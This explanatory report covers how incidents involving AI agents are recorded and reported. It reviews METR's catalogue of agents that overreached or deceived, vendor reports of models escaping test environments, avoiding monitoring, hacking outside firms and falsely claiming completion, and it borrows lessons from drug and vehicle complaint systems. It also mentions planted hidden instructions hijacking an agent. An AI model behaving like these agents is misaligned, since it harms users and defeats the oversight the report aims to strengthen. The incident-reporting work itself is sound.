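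The database added 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026 combined, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. That is fewer than half as many as the Observatory recorded in July alone. The two sets probably overlap little. Around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by type. If that share held for the 148, only about 74 would concern anything else. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, and they attribute this to its reliance on news.

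MIT also finds that the developer of the AI system is unknown in almost half of the incidents. A victim of a fake video is unlikely to know which program produced it. But if a record doesn't identify the product, the vendor can't learn from it that something needs fixing, so the agent's name is among the most useful details a user can report.

The OECD runs a monitor that works from news articles and needs no submissions from users. AI writes a summary of each event and a reason for classifying it as an incident or a hazard. The results can be odd. When newspapers reported the Observatory's July figures, the monitor produced a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for more than 300 separate incidents. It also classified a story about the British bank Barclays as an incident because more use of AI had reduced the bank's workforce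 by 5%.

Job losses have little to do with an agent misbehaving, though they may well be a harm. Comparing the number of OECD entries with the Observatory's count would mean comparing news events with individual failures. The monitor is more useful for finding articles on a topic than for measuring how often users encounter a problem, and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's contents as an official view.

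### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

Users are even less visible in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, began this catalogue for a report covering February and March 2026 and has kept adding to it. By June it included 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

METR grades each agent on how far it knowingly overreached and on *deception*, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the highest level it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then makes finer distinctions within each level.

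| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
| --- | --- |
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |
| Reports from users | 0 |

The zero is due more to how METR collected incidents than to users. An AI agent searched public documents for incidents with enough detail, and vendors' reports have far more detail than most people's complaints. METR believes most of the incidents from public documents happened during real use, though some of that use may have been by the vendors' own staff. Users may have noticed some of these incidents first and told the vendor, but METR doesn't list who noticed each one.

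Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. In the other 39, a closer look might have revealed the problem, at least to someone able to follow a technical log. METR also finds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. This is encouraging but hardly surprising, since an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue.

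The catalogue also cannot show how common such behavior is. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and kept only those it considered most interesting. It cautions that vendors may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. For someone designing lessons for users, the catalogue is most useful as a collection of detailed examples, though many would have to be left out because only an engineer could recognize them.

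### What vendors found in their own records

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September story for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included attempts to escape test environments, hijack websites and avoid monitoring. Her anonymous sources expected the total to grow.

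The vendors' total is far larger than the Observatory's 1,664, but the two figures measure different things. The vendors' total combines real use with internal tests, including tests in which staff tried to make the models misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) called the figure a "toll," which suggests tens of thousands of damaging events. However, Marcus also quoted the qualification that most incidents are not known to have caused harm, and fairly asked about the incidents it doesn't cover.

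The scale of testing accounts for some of the total. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 2% of 500,000 runs had problems, that would produce 10,000 incidents. In one experiment, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could complete it only by escaping.

An internal test usually has no ordinary user who could have noticed anything, so the incident count does not mean that users overlooked tens of thousands of worrying acts. The report also doesn't give the number of incidents that came from real use, so nobody can calculate how often users noticed one.

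The report suggests that vendors can find many incidents that public records miss. The people affected probably couldn't have noticed some of them. For instance, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and the owners would have had little chance of discovering this unless they came across their own pictures.

Vendors also miss incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without being detected. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the intrusions in July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, adds that this review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found only by scanning about 481 million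 transcripts. If that is right, Anthropic had logs of the fourth incident but at first hadn't searched enough of them to find it.

A vendor could learn how much users contribute by comparing their reports with its own findings from real use. Suppose its reviewers found 500 worrying episodes in a month, and users independently reported 20 of them. Users would have noticed and reported 4% of what the reviewers found. If users also correctly reported 60 episodes that the reviewers missed, the reviewers would have found only 20 of the 80 that users reported, or 25%. If the reviewers found the same share of all episodes, the total would be about 500 ÷ 0.25, or 2,000.

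These numbers are invented, and the estimate assumes that reviewers are no more likely to find an episode if users noticed it too. Both groups would probably catch obvious cases, such as a deleted folder, and miss subtle ones, so the real total would be higher than 2,000. But even a rough comparison would show which kinds of worrying behavior users find that the vendor's software misses.

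## How complaints about medicines, goods and cars become investigations

Researchers who collect incidents from posts and news stories can show that an agent has a problem, but they can't make its vendor investigate. Agencies that regulate medicines, consumer goods and cars can often make manufacturers investigate, and they have long relied on complaints from people with no technical training. A patient or driver seldom knows why a product failed. The complaint becomes useful when someone connects it with similar ones and looks for a cause, which these agencies have not always done.

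### Patients and the Yellow Card scheme

Thalidomide, a drug women took for nausea in pregnancy, caused birth defects that were discovered only after it went on sale. In response, the UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1965 to collect reports of suspected *adverse drug reactions*, the harmful and unintended effects of medicines. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* explains that regulators know little about a medicine's rare or slow effects when they approve it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, therefore needs reports from the people who prescribe and take medicines.

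Patients and carers, as well as doctors, can now report suspected reactions by website, app, phone or post, without having to prove that the medicine was responsible. They need to report only serious or unexpected reactions to established medicines, but all reactions to new ones, which carry a black triangle on the label. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* adds that the law requires drug companies to report reactions. If the reports point to a real danger, the MHRA can change the medicine's product information, limit the conditions it may be used to treat, or make it prescription-only.

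Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) analyzed reports, surveyed people and reviewed earlier studies for *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, the main evaluation of patient reporting. They concluded that patients add something to what professionals report. Patients reported different types of drugs and reactions, and also described how the reactions had affected their lives. For example, a doctor might record only "dizziness", while the patient explains that she no longer dares to drive. The relatives of chatbot users similarly described changes that the users often left out. These differences don't show that patients' reports are correct, so the findings support collecting both kinds of report rather than preferring those from patients.

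Patients face much the same difficulty as people who use agents. A headache after a new pill could come from the pill, the illness or a bad night's sleep. Murphy and Lee note in *How patient reporters identify adverse drug reactions* that questions remain about how well patients can tell the difference. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* describes interviews with 15 Canadians, only two of whom had used the national reporting system. Many were confused about which symptoms to blame on a drug, and some complained that they heard nothing after reporting. Even so, Canadian consumers filed more reports than physicians did between 2000 and 2014.

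### How many reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) provides the best-known estimate of the share of reactions that such schemes miss. It compiles 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. Researchers in each study searched intensively for reactions, usually in hospitals or general practices, and checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was somewhat lower, at 85%.

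These figures mostly describe reporting by health professionals, not patients, and Hazell and Shakir called for more research on direct patient reporting. The figures also don't separate doctors who recognized a reaction but didn't report it from doctors who never recognized it. The 6% of reactions that were reported is therefore closer to the hit rate multiplied by the reporting rate than to the reporting rate alone. It would be a mistake to use the 94% that went unreported as an estimate for AI agents.

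That figure can't safely be applied to any one medicine either, because reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national program. At one Australian center, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compares Yellow Cards with hospital records for 20 types of reaction in the UK. The number of Yellow Cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were incomplete too, or that the two sources classified cases differently.

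An agency therefore can't find the true number of cases by multiplying its reports by a standard factor. The right factor is about 17 if 94% of cases go unreported, but about 7 if 85% do.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The MHRA doesn't know what share of reactions are reported, but it can compare the reports with one another. If liver damage appears in a much larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports, that drug deserves a closer look. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) measures this difference. *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* names it as the measure used with the Yellow Card database.

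The same calculation would work for agents, including in the public reporting system for AI that Dai and colleagues propose. As an invented example, suppose an agency has 2,200 complaints, 200 of which are about a product called Agent A.

| | Falsely claimed to have finished | Any other complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 30 (*a*) | 170 (*b*) | 200 |
| All other agents | 50 (*c*) | 1,950 (*d*) | 2,000 |

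The PRR is [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]. False claims of completion account for 30 of the 200 complaints about Agent A (0.15) and 50 of the 2,000 complaints about the other agents (0.025), so the PRR is 0.15 / 0.025 = 6. If the proportion were the same for Agent A as for the others, only 5 of its 200 complaints would have been about this fault.

*Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives the usual thresholds for a signal as at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared grows as the counts move further from what chance would produce, and here it is about 77. A new agent with only 20 complaints, three of them about false completion, would also meet these thresholds. Its PRR against the same 2,000 would also be 6, and its chi-squared would be nearly 8.

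When thresholds are low, an agency that checks thousands of pairs of products and faults will flag some by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* therefore adds a statistical correction for the number of pairs tested.

Under-reporting doesn't change the PRR if it affects every kind of problem equally. If Agent A's users had reported every kind of problem half as often, there would be 15 complaints out of 100 instead of 30 out of 200, and the ratio would still be 6. But because the PRR uses only the proportions of complaints, it can't show how risky the agent is. The 200 complaints could come from 10,000 tasks or 10 million, and the PRR would be the same. The Observatory's counts have the same limitation.

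An agent can have a high PRR for a fault even if it has that fault no more often than its competitors. Two agents might each carry out a million tasks and each draw 30 complaints about false completion, while the first draws 170 other complaints and the second draws 1,170. False completion then makes up 15% of complaints about the first agent and 2.5% of complaints about the second. Their failure rates are the same, but the first agent's share is six times as high because it has fewer other problems. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* accordingly treats a raised ratio as a potential concern that needs further investigation.

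Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a news story about Agent A's false claims prompted 60 more of its users to report one, false claims would make up 90 of its 260 reports, and the PRR would rise from 6 to nearly 14 although the agent hadn't changed. If the story were instead about Agent A deleting files, and 800 people reported that, false claims would make up only 30 of 1,000 reports. The PRR would fall to 1.2, below the threshold, and a real fault could be missed. Avery and colleagues asked for research on how publicity affects the number and type of patients' reports. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* attributes part of the long rise in Yellow Cards to greater awareness.

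### Following a complaint through SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles complaints about thousands of kinds of household products. Since March 2011 it has published many of these complaints on SaferProducts.gov, a website Congress ordered after a wave of recalls. If a space heater starts to smoke and its owner files a report, the law requires the report to describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer and give at least an approximate date. The owner must also say what kind of reporter they are, provide contact details, confirm that the account is true and agree to its publication. A risk of injury counts as harm, so the owner can report the heater even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

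According to CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency normally has up to five business days to check the report and send it to the manufacturer. It publishes the report ten business days after that, so the whole process takes about three weeks. The manufacturer can comment at any time and can choose to have its comment published beside the report. Consumer Federation of America (2018), an advocacy group, found that manufacturers had commented on 53% of reports.

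Staff also review every report, and CPSC says that a report may contribute to a recall, a penalty or a new safety rule. A complaint can require the manufacturer to act too, because a company that receives information reasonably suggesting a hazard must tell the agency immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. If the company isn't sure, it normally has no more than ten working days to investigate.

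The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the site's first four months in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011). It found that only 38% of the 5,464 reports met the requirements for publication. The commission kept the rest for its own use and generally didn't ask the senders for the missing information.

Manufacturers nevertheless worried that the site would publish too much. They argued that people with no firsthand knowledge could file reports, that a vague description might not identify the product, and that ten days was too short to investigate. A false report could also damage a company's reputation before the agency had dealt with its objection.

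The rules address some of these complaints. CPSC doesn't publish anonymous reports, and the site carries a notice that the agency doesn't guarantee the reports' accuracy. A manufacturer can claim that a report is *materially inaccurate*, meaning false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product, but it must supply evidence. If the agency agrees, it corrects the report, adds information to it or leaves it off the site, though it prefers correction to removal. Congress later allowed up to five extra days for these disputes.

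The early figures suggest that manufacturers were right to worry about accuracy, but that the safeguard worked. Manufacturers made 223 claims of inaccuracy, and the agency accepted 149 in full, equal to about 7% of the reports that met the requirements. In 119 of the 149, the consumer had named the wrong manufacturer. A few claims were harder to judge, such as one about a report that blamed a stove for a gas leak when a technician had found a loose pipe. The agency rejected 43 claims, mostly because the manufacturer hadn't proved its case.

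The objection that people reporting may lack firsthand knowledge is weaker. In 61% of published reports, the victim was the person reporting or a relative. The agency also didn't want to turn away firefighters and doctors, who may understand the danger better than the owner. The same reasoning supports accepting reports from bystanders who notice what an AI agent has done.

Manufacturers wanted to require a model or serial number in each report because a product can change from year to year while keeping its name. The agency expected this rule to reduce the number of reports, since people may not have the number and some products don't have one. Congress compromised by requiring the agency to ask people who left the number out to supply it or a photograph. The agency initially said that 84% of published reports had model information or a serial number, but this included entries such as "cookie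 sheet, nonstick." GAO found actual model or serial numbers in 72%.

People also need to know that a reporting process exists before they can use it. For GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2013), auditors asked 37 consumers to try the agency's reporting site, and none had heard of it before. Most found it fairly easy to use, but some thought it would list safe products, and others said that having to register might stop them from finishing a report. The agency has since redesigned the site but may now be less able to act on reports. According to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts.

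### Teslas that braked for no visible reason

In late 2021, US drivers began telling the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, that their new Teslas were braking suddenly on open highways. On February 16, 2022, the agency opened an investigation of about 416,000 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reports 354 complaints over nine months, about one for every 1,200 cars, and no crashes.

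The drivers didn't know why their cars had braked, but their complaints were easy to connect because they described the same visible event. It happened in two related models, with the driver-assistance system on and usually with nothing ahead. Drivers also shared a name for it, "phantom braking."

Press coverage may have increased the number of complaints. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, notes that the Washington Post had published a widely read article on the problem earlier that month. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that closed the case, says that complaints coincided with news stories, an earlier recall and the opening of the investigation. By May 4, 2022, the agency had 758 complaints.

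It is hard to tell how much of that increase the investigation caused. The closing notice lists 99 complaints at the end of 2021 and 314 when the case opened. The opening notice gave the second figure as 354, and the closing notice contains no explanation for the difference. By the closing notice's figures, complaints were already arriving at about 32 a week in early 2022. In the 11 weeks after the opening, they arrived at 37 to 40 a week, depending on which starting figure is right. That is a small change, though the Post's article and the earlier recall may already have raised the rate before the case opened.

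NHTSA also sent Tesla two formal requests for data and learned of 25,731 incidents in the company's records, about 22 times the 1,182 complaints it eventually received itself. Some of the data fitted Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, a connection drivers could not have made from the road.

The agency closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to do anything. The cars had typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, drivers had usually overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator, and investigators had found no collisions. Tesla had also released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but drivers may also have grown used to the braking or stopped bothering to report it. NHTSA said that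 closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

The complaints had raised a reasonable question, but it took more than four years to conclude that the danger seemed low. Agents change much faster than that, and a finding about a version nobody uses anymore would do little to help people using its successor.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

The ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position when the driver's knee bumped the keys. The engine then stopped, and in a crash the airbags might not inflate. GM recalled the first of these cars in February 2014. By June 2015, the recall had grown to 8.7 million vehicles and the defect had been linked to more than 110 deaths, according to *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* (Scovel, 2015). Scovel was the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes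 NHTSA.

Drivers began describing the fault more than ten years before the recall. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to NHTSA that the slightest touch could turn off the car. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2015) counted 9,266 complaints about the affected cars between 2003 and the recall, though many were unrelated to the switch.

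NHTSA failed to connect the relevant complaints partly because of how people had labeled them. Its contractors filed the Saturn complaint under "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch." GM's own staff had reported the same problem, and GM filed one of their reports under engine cooling and another under electrical faults. The NHTSA employee who first read complaints estimated that consumers named the wrong part of the car in 50% to 75% of them. This isn't surprising, since the form asks people to choose among 18 parts without explaining the terms. Drivers can describe what happened, but someone with more training should identify the part.

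A Wisconsin state trooper did make the connection in a February 2007 report on a fatal Cobalt crash. A search of NHTSA's website had turned up five complaints of Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably moved in the same way in this crash and kept the airbags from inflating. NHTSA had a copy of the report, and its own crash investigation suggested the same thing.

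In November 2007, an NHTSA panel nevertheless decided not to investigate why airbags in the Cobalt and Ion weren't inflating. Its members believed the airbags hadn't inflated because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. An investigator had also calculated that airbag complaints were no more common than for similar cars. Unlike the PRR, that calculation accounted for the number of cars. But it compared only complaints about airbags, and the evidence of the cause was in complaints about engines stopping. Better statistics on airbag complaints therefore probably wouldn't have helped. In 2010, a staff member suggested looking again, then dropped the idea because the rate of complaints was falling.

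The agency also had too few people reading complaints. From 2010, one employee screened them all and spent about half of each day on other work. By 2014, about 330 complaints came in each working day, which would leave about 44 seconds for each in a four-hour shift of reading. The employee passed on about 10% of complaints for closer review. For the recalled GM cars, in the period before the recall for which notes exist, the figure was only 27 of 926, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 were about front airbags failing to inflate. The specialists who read them, some of whom had no training in airbags, saw "no actionable trend" or "minimal hazard." Software can now help with this reading, and a language model might well have grouped the complaints about knees and keys however they were labeled, but someone would still have had to understand that a stalled engine could disable the airbags.

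The number of complaints was a poor guide to the danger in both cases. NHTSA received more than a thousand complaints about Teslas that slowed down and found no crashes. The trooper's report drew on just five complaints about the Cobalt to identify a defect that killed people. Agencies that investigate whatever draws the most complaints will tend to favor faults that are easy to notice and describe.

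### What complaints about agents lack

A complaint about a car names its make, model and year, which is usually enough to find other complaints about the same design. People who complain about an agent may know its name but seldom know its version or the model inside it, and bystanders often can't name the product. A vendor can also change the version or the model overnight. The flattering version of ChatGPT, for example, had the same name as the one before it.

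Most complaints about agents also have no obvious official destination. The CPSC must forward a qualifying complaint and publish it by a deadline, even if the manufacturer objects. Someone who uses a vendor's feedback button relies on the vendor to read the complaint and tell anyone else who should know. The AI Incident Database and the Observatory can make a case public, but vendors don't have to answer them.

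They also can't demand a vendor's records, as NHTSA did with Tesla. That power matters even more for agents, because an investigator may need the activity logs to connect two complaints. But access alone isn't enough. In the GM case, NHTSA had the crash reports and the complaints, but its staff didn't understand the airbags well enough to use them.

Finally, car and product regulators can seek a recall, and the MHRA can restrict a medicine. A vendor can withdraw a faulty agent far more easily than a carmaker can repair millions of cars, and sometimes does so without an order, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. The power to compel a withdrawal matters most when the vendor doesn't agree that there is a fault, or when many of its customers enjoy the fault.

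## Designing the report form and routing the report

A form can collect some of the details that complaints about agents usually lack, but only if people can find it and understand its questions. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies currently offer. The study was a joint project of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay.

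The researchers inspected 40 popular products and features that use AI to produce text, images or recommendations. Eight gave users no way to comment on the AI. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google's search summaries and six of eBay's own features. For each one, the researchers recorded 16 aspects of the design, such as where users started giving feedback and which problems the form listed. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products from a smaller set of 12 on 11 measures of usability.

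Many of the forms were hard to find. Some products showed the feedback icons only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and a few accepted feedback on their website but not on a phone. The wording was often unclear. Users could complain that a model was "being lazy" or showed "overactive refusal," and one kind of menu item was labeled only "Report," with no explanation of its purpose.

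Every list of preset problems covered answer quality, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content, and those options were sometimes in a submenu. Users who see only options about accuracy and tone may conclude that the company doesn't want reports of anything worse.

The screenshots date from March 2025, so companies may have fixed some of these faults since. Most of the products gave answers rather than taking actions, so the companies had less reason to ask users about overreach.

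### What 13 people made of a better form

Frik and colleagues then built a clickable prototype. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to the AI's output opened a form with eight preset problems and an optional text box. After submitting the form, users saw a thank-you message with a link to withdraw their feedback. Thirteen eBay buyers and sellers, aged 36 to 70, tried the prototype in one-hour video interviews. The researchers asked them to imagine a problem, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and show how they would report it to eBay.

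All the participants noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they were below the output. But some who had been given a serious problem thought the buttons were for rating the answer, so they looked in menus for a way to report the problem. Others expected to report it to the chatbot itself. That would be a mistake with a chatbot like Grok, which invented ticket numbers for a review that didn't exist. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the buttons. This option is even more necessary for agents, because a user whose folder has disappeared won't be thinking about rating an answer.

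Participants liked the preset options and thought they would help the complaint reach the right people. They had more trouble with the options about harm. "Unsafe" made them think of physical danger, and they doubted that they could judge whether something was a legal or privacy violation. The researchers suggest calling these "potential" issues. A form for reporting agents could avoid this by listing things a user can see, such as "It did something I didn't ask for" or "It sent something to the wrong person," though nobody seems to have tested such options.

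Most participants thought a screenshot could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't attach one. Some assumed the company already had a record of the session.

The interviews are good evidence of which words confuse people. But participants were reacting to imaginary problems and had been asked to report them, so the interviews can't reliably show whether the new form would produce more or better reports. eBay funded the academic researchers, employed the other two authors and reviewed the paper for confidential information. The academics ran the interviews, which reduces the concern about eBay's influence but doesn't remove it.

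A vendor learns almost nothing about a misbehaving agent from a thumbs-down without details. Frik and colleagues consider such a rating better than no feedback. That may be true for measuring satisfaction, though the flattering ChatGPT update showed that ratings can mislead.

### Helping people explain what was wrong

People sometimes sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. WeAudit, a website built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, guides users through finding and describing harmful patterns in AI-generated images. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it with 45 university students. The students spent 40 minutes examining the image generator Stable Diffusion and could then discuss their findings online for three weeks.

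A user types a description of an image and can view the results beside those of a second description. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people," which were of much better quality. About 74% of the students' 164 reports involved such a comparison.

On the report form, users then describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. They can highlight the relevant images and tick a box if the problem concerns their own identity or people they know. The form includes the description of a fix mainly because it often makes the complaint clearer.

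In a survey afterward, 31 of the 45 students said the structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms. No group wrote reports without the structure, so this is only their opinion. Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry found the reports useful, but Deng and colleagues also identified dozens that were hard to interpret.

Comparing outputs is harder with an agent, because repeating a task could repeat the harm, such as deleting a folder. The question about a fix is easier to adapt to agents. The form can ask "What should the agent have done?" to find out what the user meant, which logs don't record.

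WeAudit also showed users examples of earlier findings. Students who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each description they tried, but many of those reports were close variations on the examples. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags students used for affected groups. Examples on a form will probably bring in more reports of known faults but do less to reveal new ones.

### Why a majority can reject a good report

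To see whether other laypeople could follow the reports, Deng and colleagues recruited 84 online workers to check them. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the AI's behavior harmful, whether or not they agreed. When many checkers failed to understand a report, the usual reason was unclear writing.

In a few cases, however, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who reported these cases belonged to minority groups that had few members among the checkers.

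Majority voting can work badly when few checkers can recognize the problem. Suppose an agent's message contains a word that is insulting in one language, and only the one checker in ten who speaks that language understands the report. If five checkers read it, the chance that at least three understand it is under 1%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 checkers, the chance that at least one understands rises to about 88%, and a majority becomes even less likely. A vendor that uses lay checkers should therefore give a report a closer look if even one of them can explain the problem. This also lets more bad reports through, so the closer look has to take fairly little effort.

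Many reports about agents don't need a vote at all. Whether an agent sent an email is a question for the activity log.

### The evidence an investigator needs

Existing forms collect little of the evidence that Ezell and colleagues want for investigating agent incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 questions. Most asked only for the model's name, or left further details to an open text box.

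Developers told the researchers that they also need to know which version of the model was used, how the user accessed it, and where the user was, since laws differ by location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people may use it on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Users shouldn't have to look these details up.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who can supply it |
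| --- | --- | --- |
| The request and what the user meant by it | Whether the agent exceeded its task | Software for the exact words, the user for the meaning |
| What happened as a result | Who was harmed and how badly | User or bystander |
| Activity log | The order of the agent's steps | Software, if someone has kept the log |
| Version, model and settings | Whether other reports concern the same product | Software |
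| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent or one of its tools failed | Software or the deployer |
| Emails, files and web pages the agent read | Whether an outsider planted instructions | Software |
| The deployer's standing instructions | Whether the deployer caused the behavior | Deployer |

A layperson can fill in only two of the seven rows, one of them only partly, but the vendor may have no other source for that information. Bystanders can describe the result and forward any message they received. They may lack an account or prefer not to give their name, and only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

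### A complete report of emails sent to the wrong people

Suppose Ana works at the front desk of a music school. She asks the school's agent to tell the parents of the Tuesday violin group that this week's lesson starts at 5 p.m. The group has four children, but the agent emails 46 families and names the four children in the message. Ana finds out when a piano student's mother phones. She stops the agent, checks the sent messages and clicks "Report a problem."

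| Part of the report | Content | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of problem | It sent something to the wrong person | Ana chooses |
| Is it still happening? | No, I stopped it | Ana chooses |
| What happened? | "It emailed 46 families instead of 4. The email names four children." | Ana types |
| What should the agent have done? | "Emailed only the parents of the Tuesday violin group." | Ana types |
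| How did you find out? | "A piano student's mother phoned at 2:40." | Ana types |
| May we contact you? | Yes, at my work address | Ana chooses |
| Original request | Ana's exact words, 2:05 p.m. | Software |
| Product | Agent and model versions, settings, desktop app | Software |
| Activity log | Nine steps, from the request until Ana stopped the agent | Software |
| Tools used | Contact search for "Tuesday," 46 results; email tool, 46 messages | Software |
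| Permissions | Allowed to email contacts without asking | Software |
| Material read | Contact list and lesson timetable | Software |

Ana has typed three short answers, which should take about a minute. If she had said the agent was still sending emails, the form should have shown her how to stop it before asking anything else.

Ana's three answers don't identify the cause, because she would have typed the same ones if something else had gone wrong. The log shows that the agent searched the contacts for "Tuesday" and wrote to everyone with a lesson that day. If it had searched for the violin group and still received 46 names, the fault would probably be in the school's contact program. If the timetable had contained a hidden line telling AI agents to write to every family, an outsider would have hijacked the agent.

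The software should copy the log as soon as Ana opens the form, in case someone deletes the chat later. It should take the log from the program that runs the agent, not from the agent's own summary.

The report is about a leak of children's names, and its attachments could also easily leak them again. The software can replace names and addresses with codes, include only the steps of this task and let Ana see everything before she sends it. It can't clean up what Ana types, so the form should also ask her not to name the children. The school may want the manager to approve anything that goes to the vendor.

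Most participants in the eBay study thought a record of the session would help solve the problem, but one was unhappy about including it, partly because it wasn't clear how far back the record went. The researchers also showed participants a switch for leaving out their user ID. Most weren't very concerned about being identified, a few doubted the switch would work, and some preferred to be identifiable so eBay could ask them questions.

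The form should give Ana a reference number and a copy of her report. Frik and colleagues advise companies to thank people without promising a personal reply, which is reasonable for complaints about a dull answer, but someone who reports a leak of children's names deserves to hear whether anyone has looked at the report. The vendor can limit the work by sending the same update to everyone who reported the same fault.

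The attachments also make reports faster to check. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the vendor received about 504 reports, of which four were true. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 84 hours. If software could group or close nine-tenths of them by checking the logs, as the automatic checker did for reported phishing emails, staff would need only about eight hours. The vendor would also have to read a sample of the closed reports to make sure the software wasn't discarding true ones.

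Attachments also help the vendor detect deliberately false reports. It can look up Ana's task in its own records, whereas a screenshot may be forged. But it shouldn't reject a bystander's report for lacking a log the bystander couldn't have had.

### Sending one report to several organizations

Ana's report mainly helps one vendor. But a flaw in one model could reappear in dozens of products, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Filling in the forms to report such a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

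FLARE-AI, a free website announced on July 1, 2026, prepares one report for several recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers determine which questions come next, so people see only the ones relevant to their case.

The third question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated. If it does, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report and explains which authorities to contact. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey, the AI Incident Database, gave such guidance on its form.

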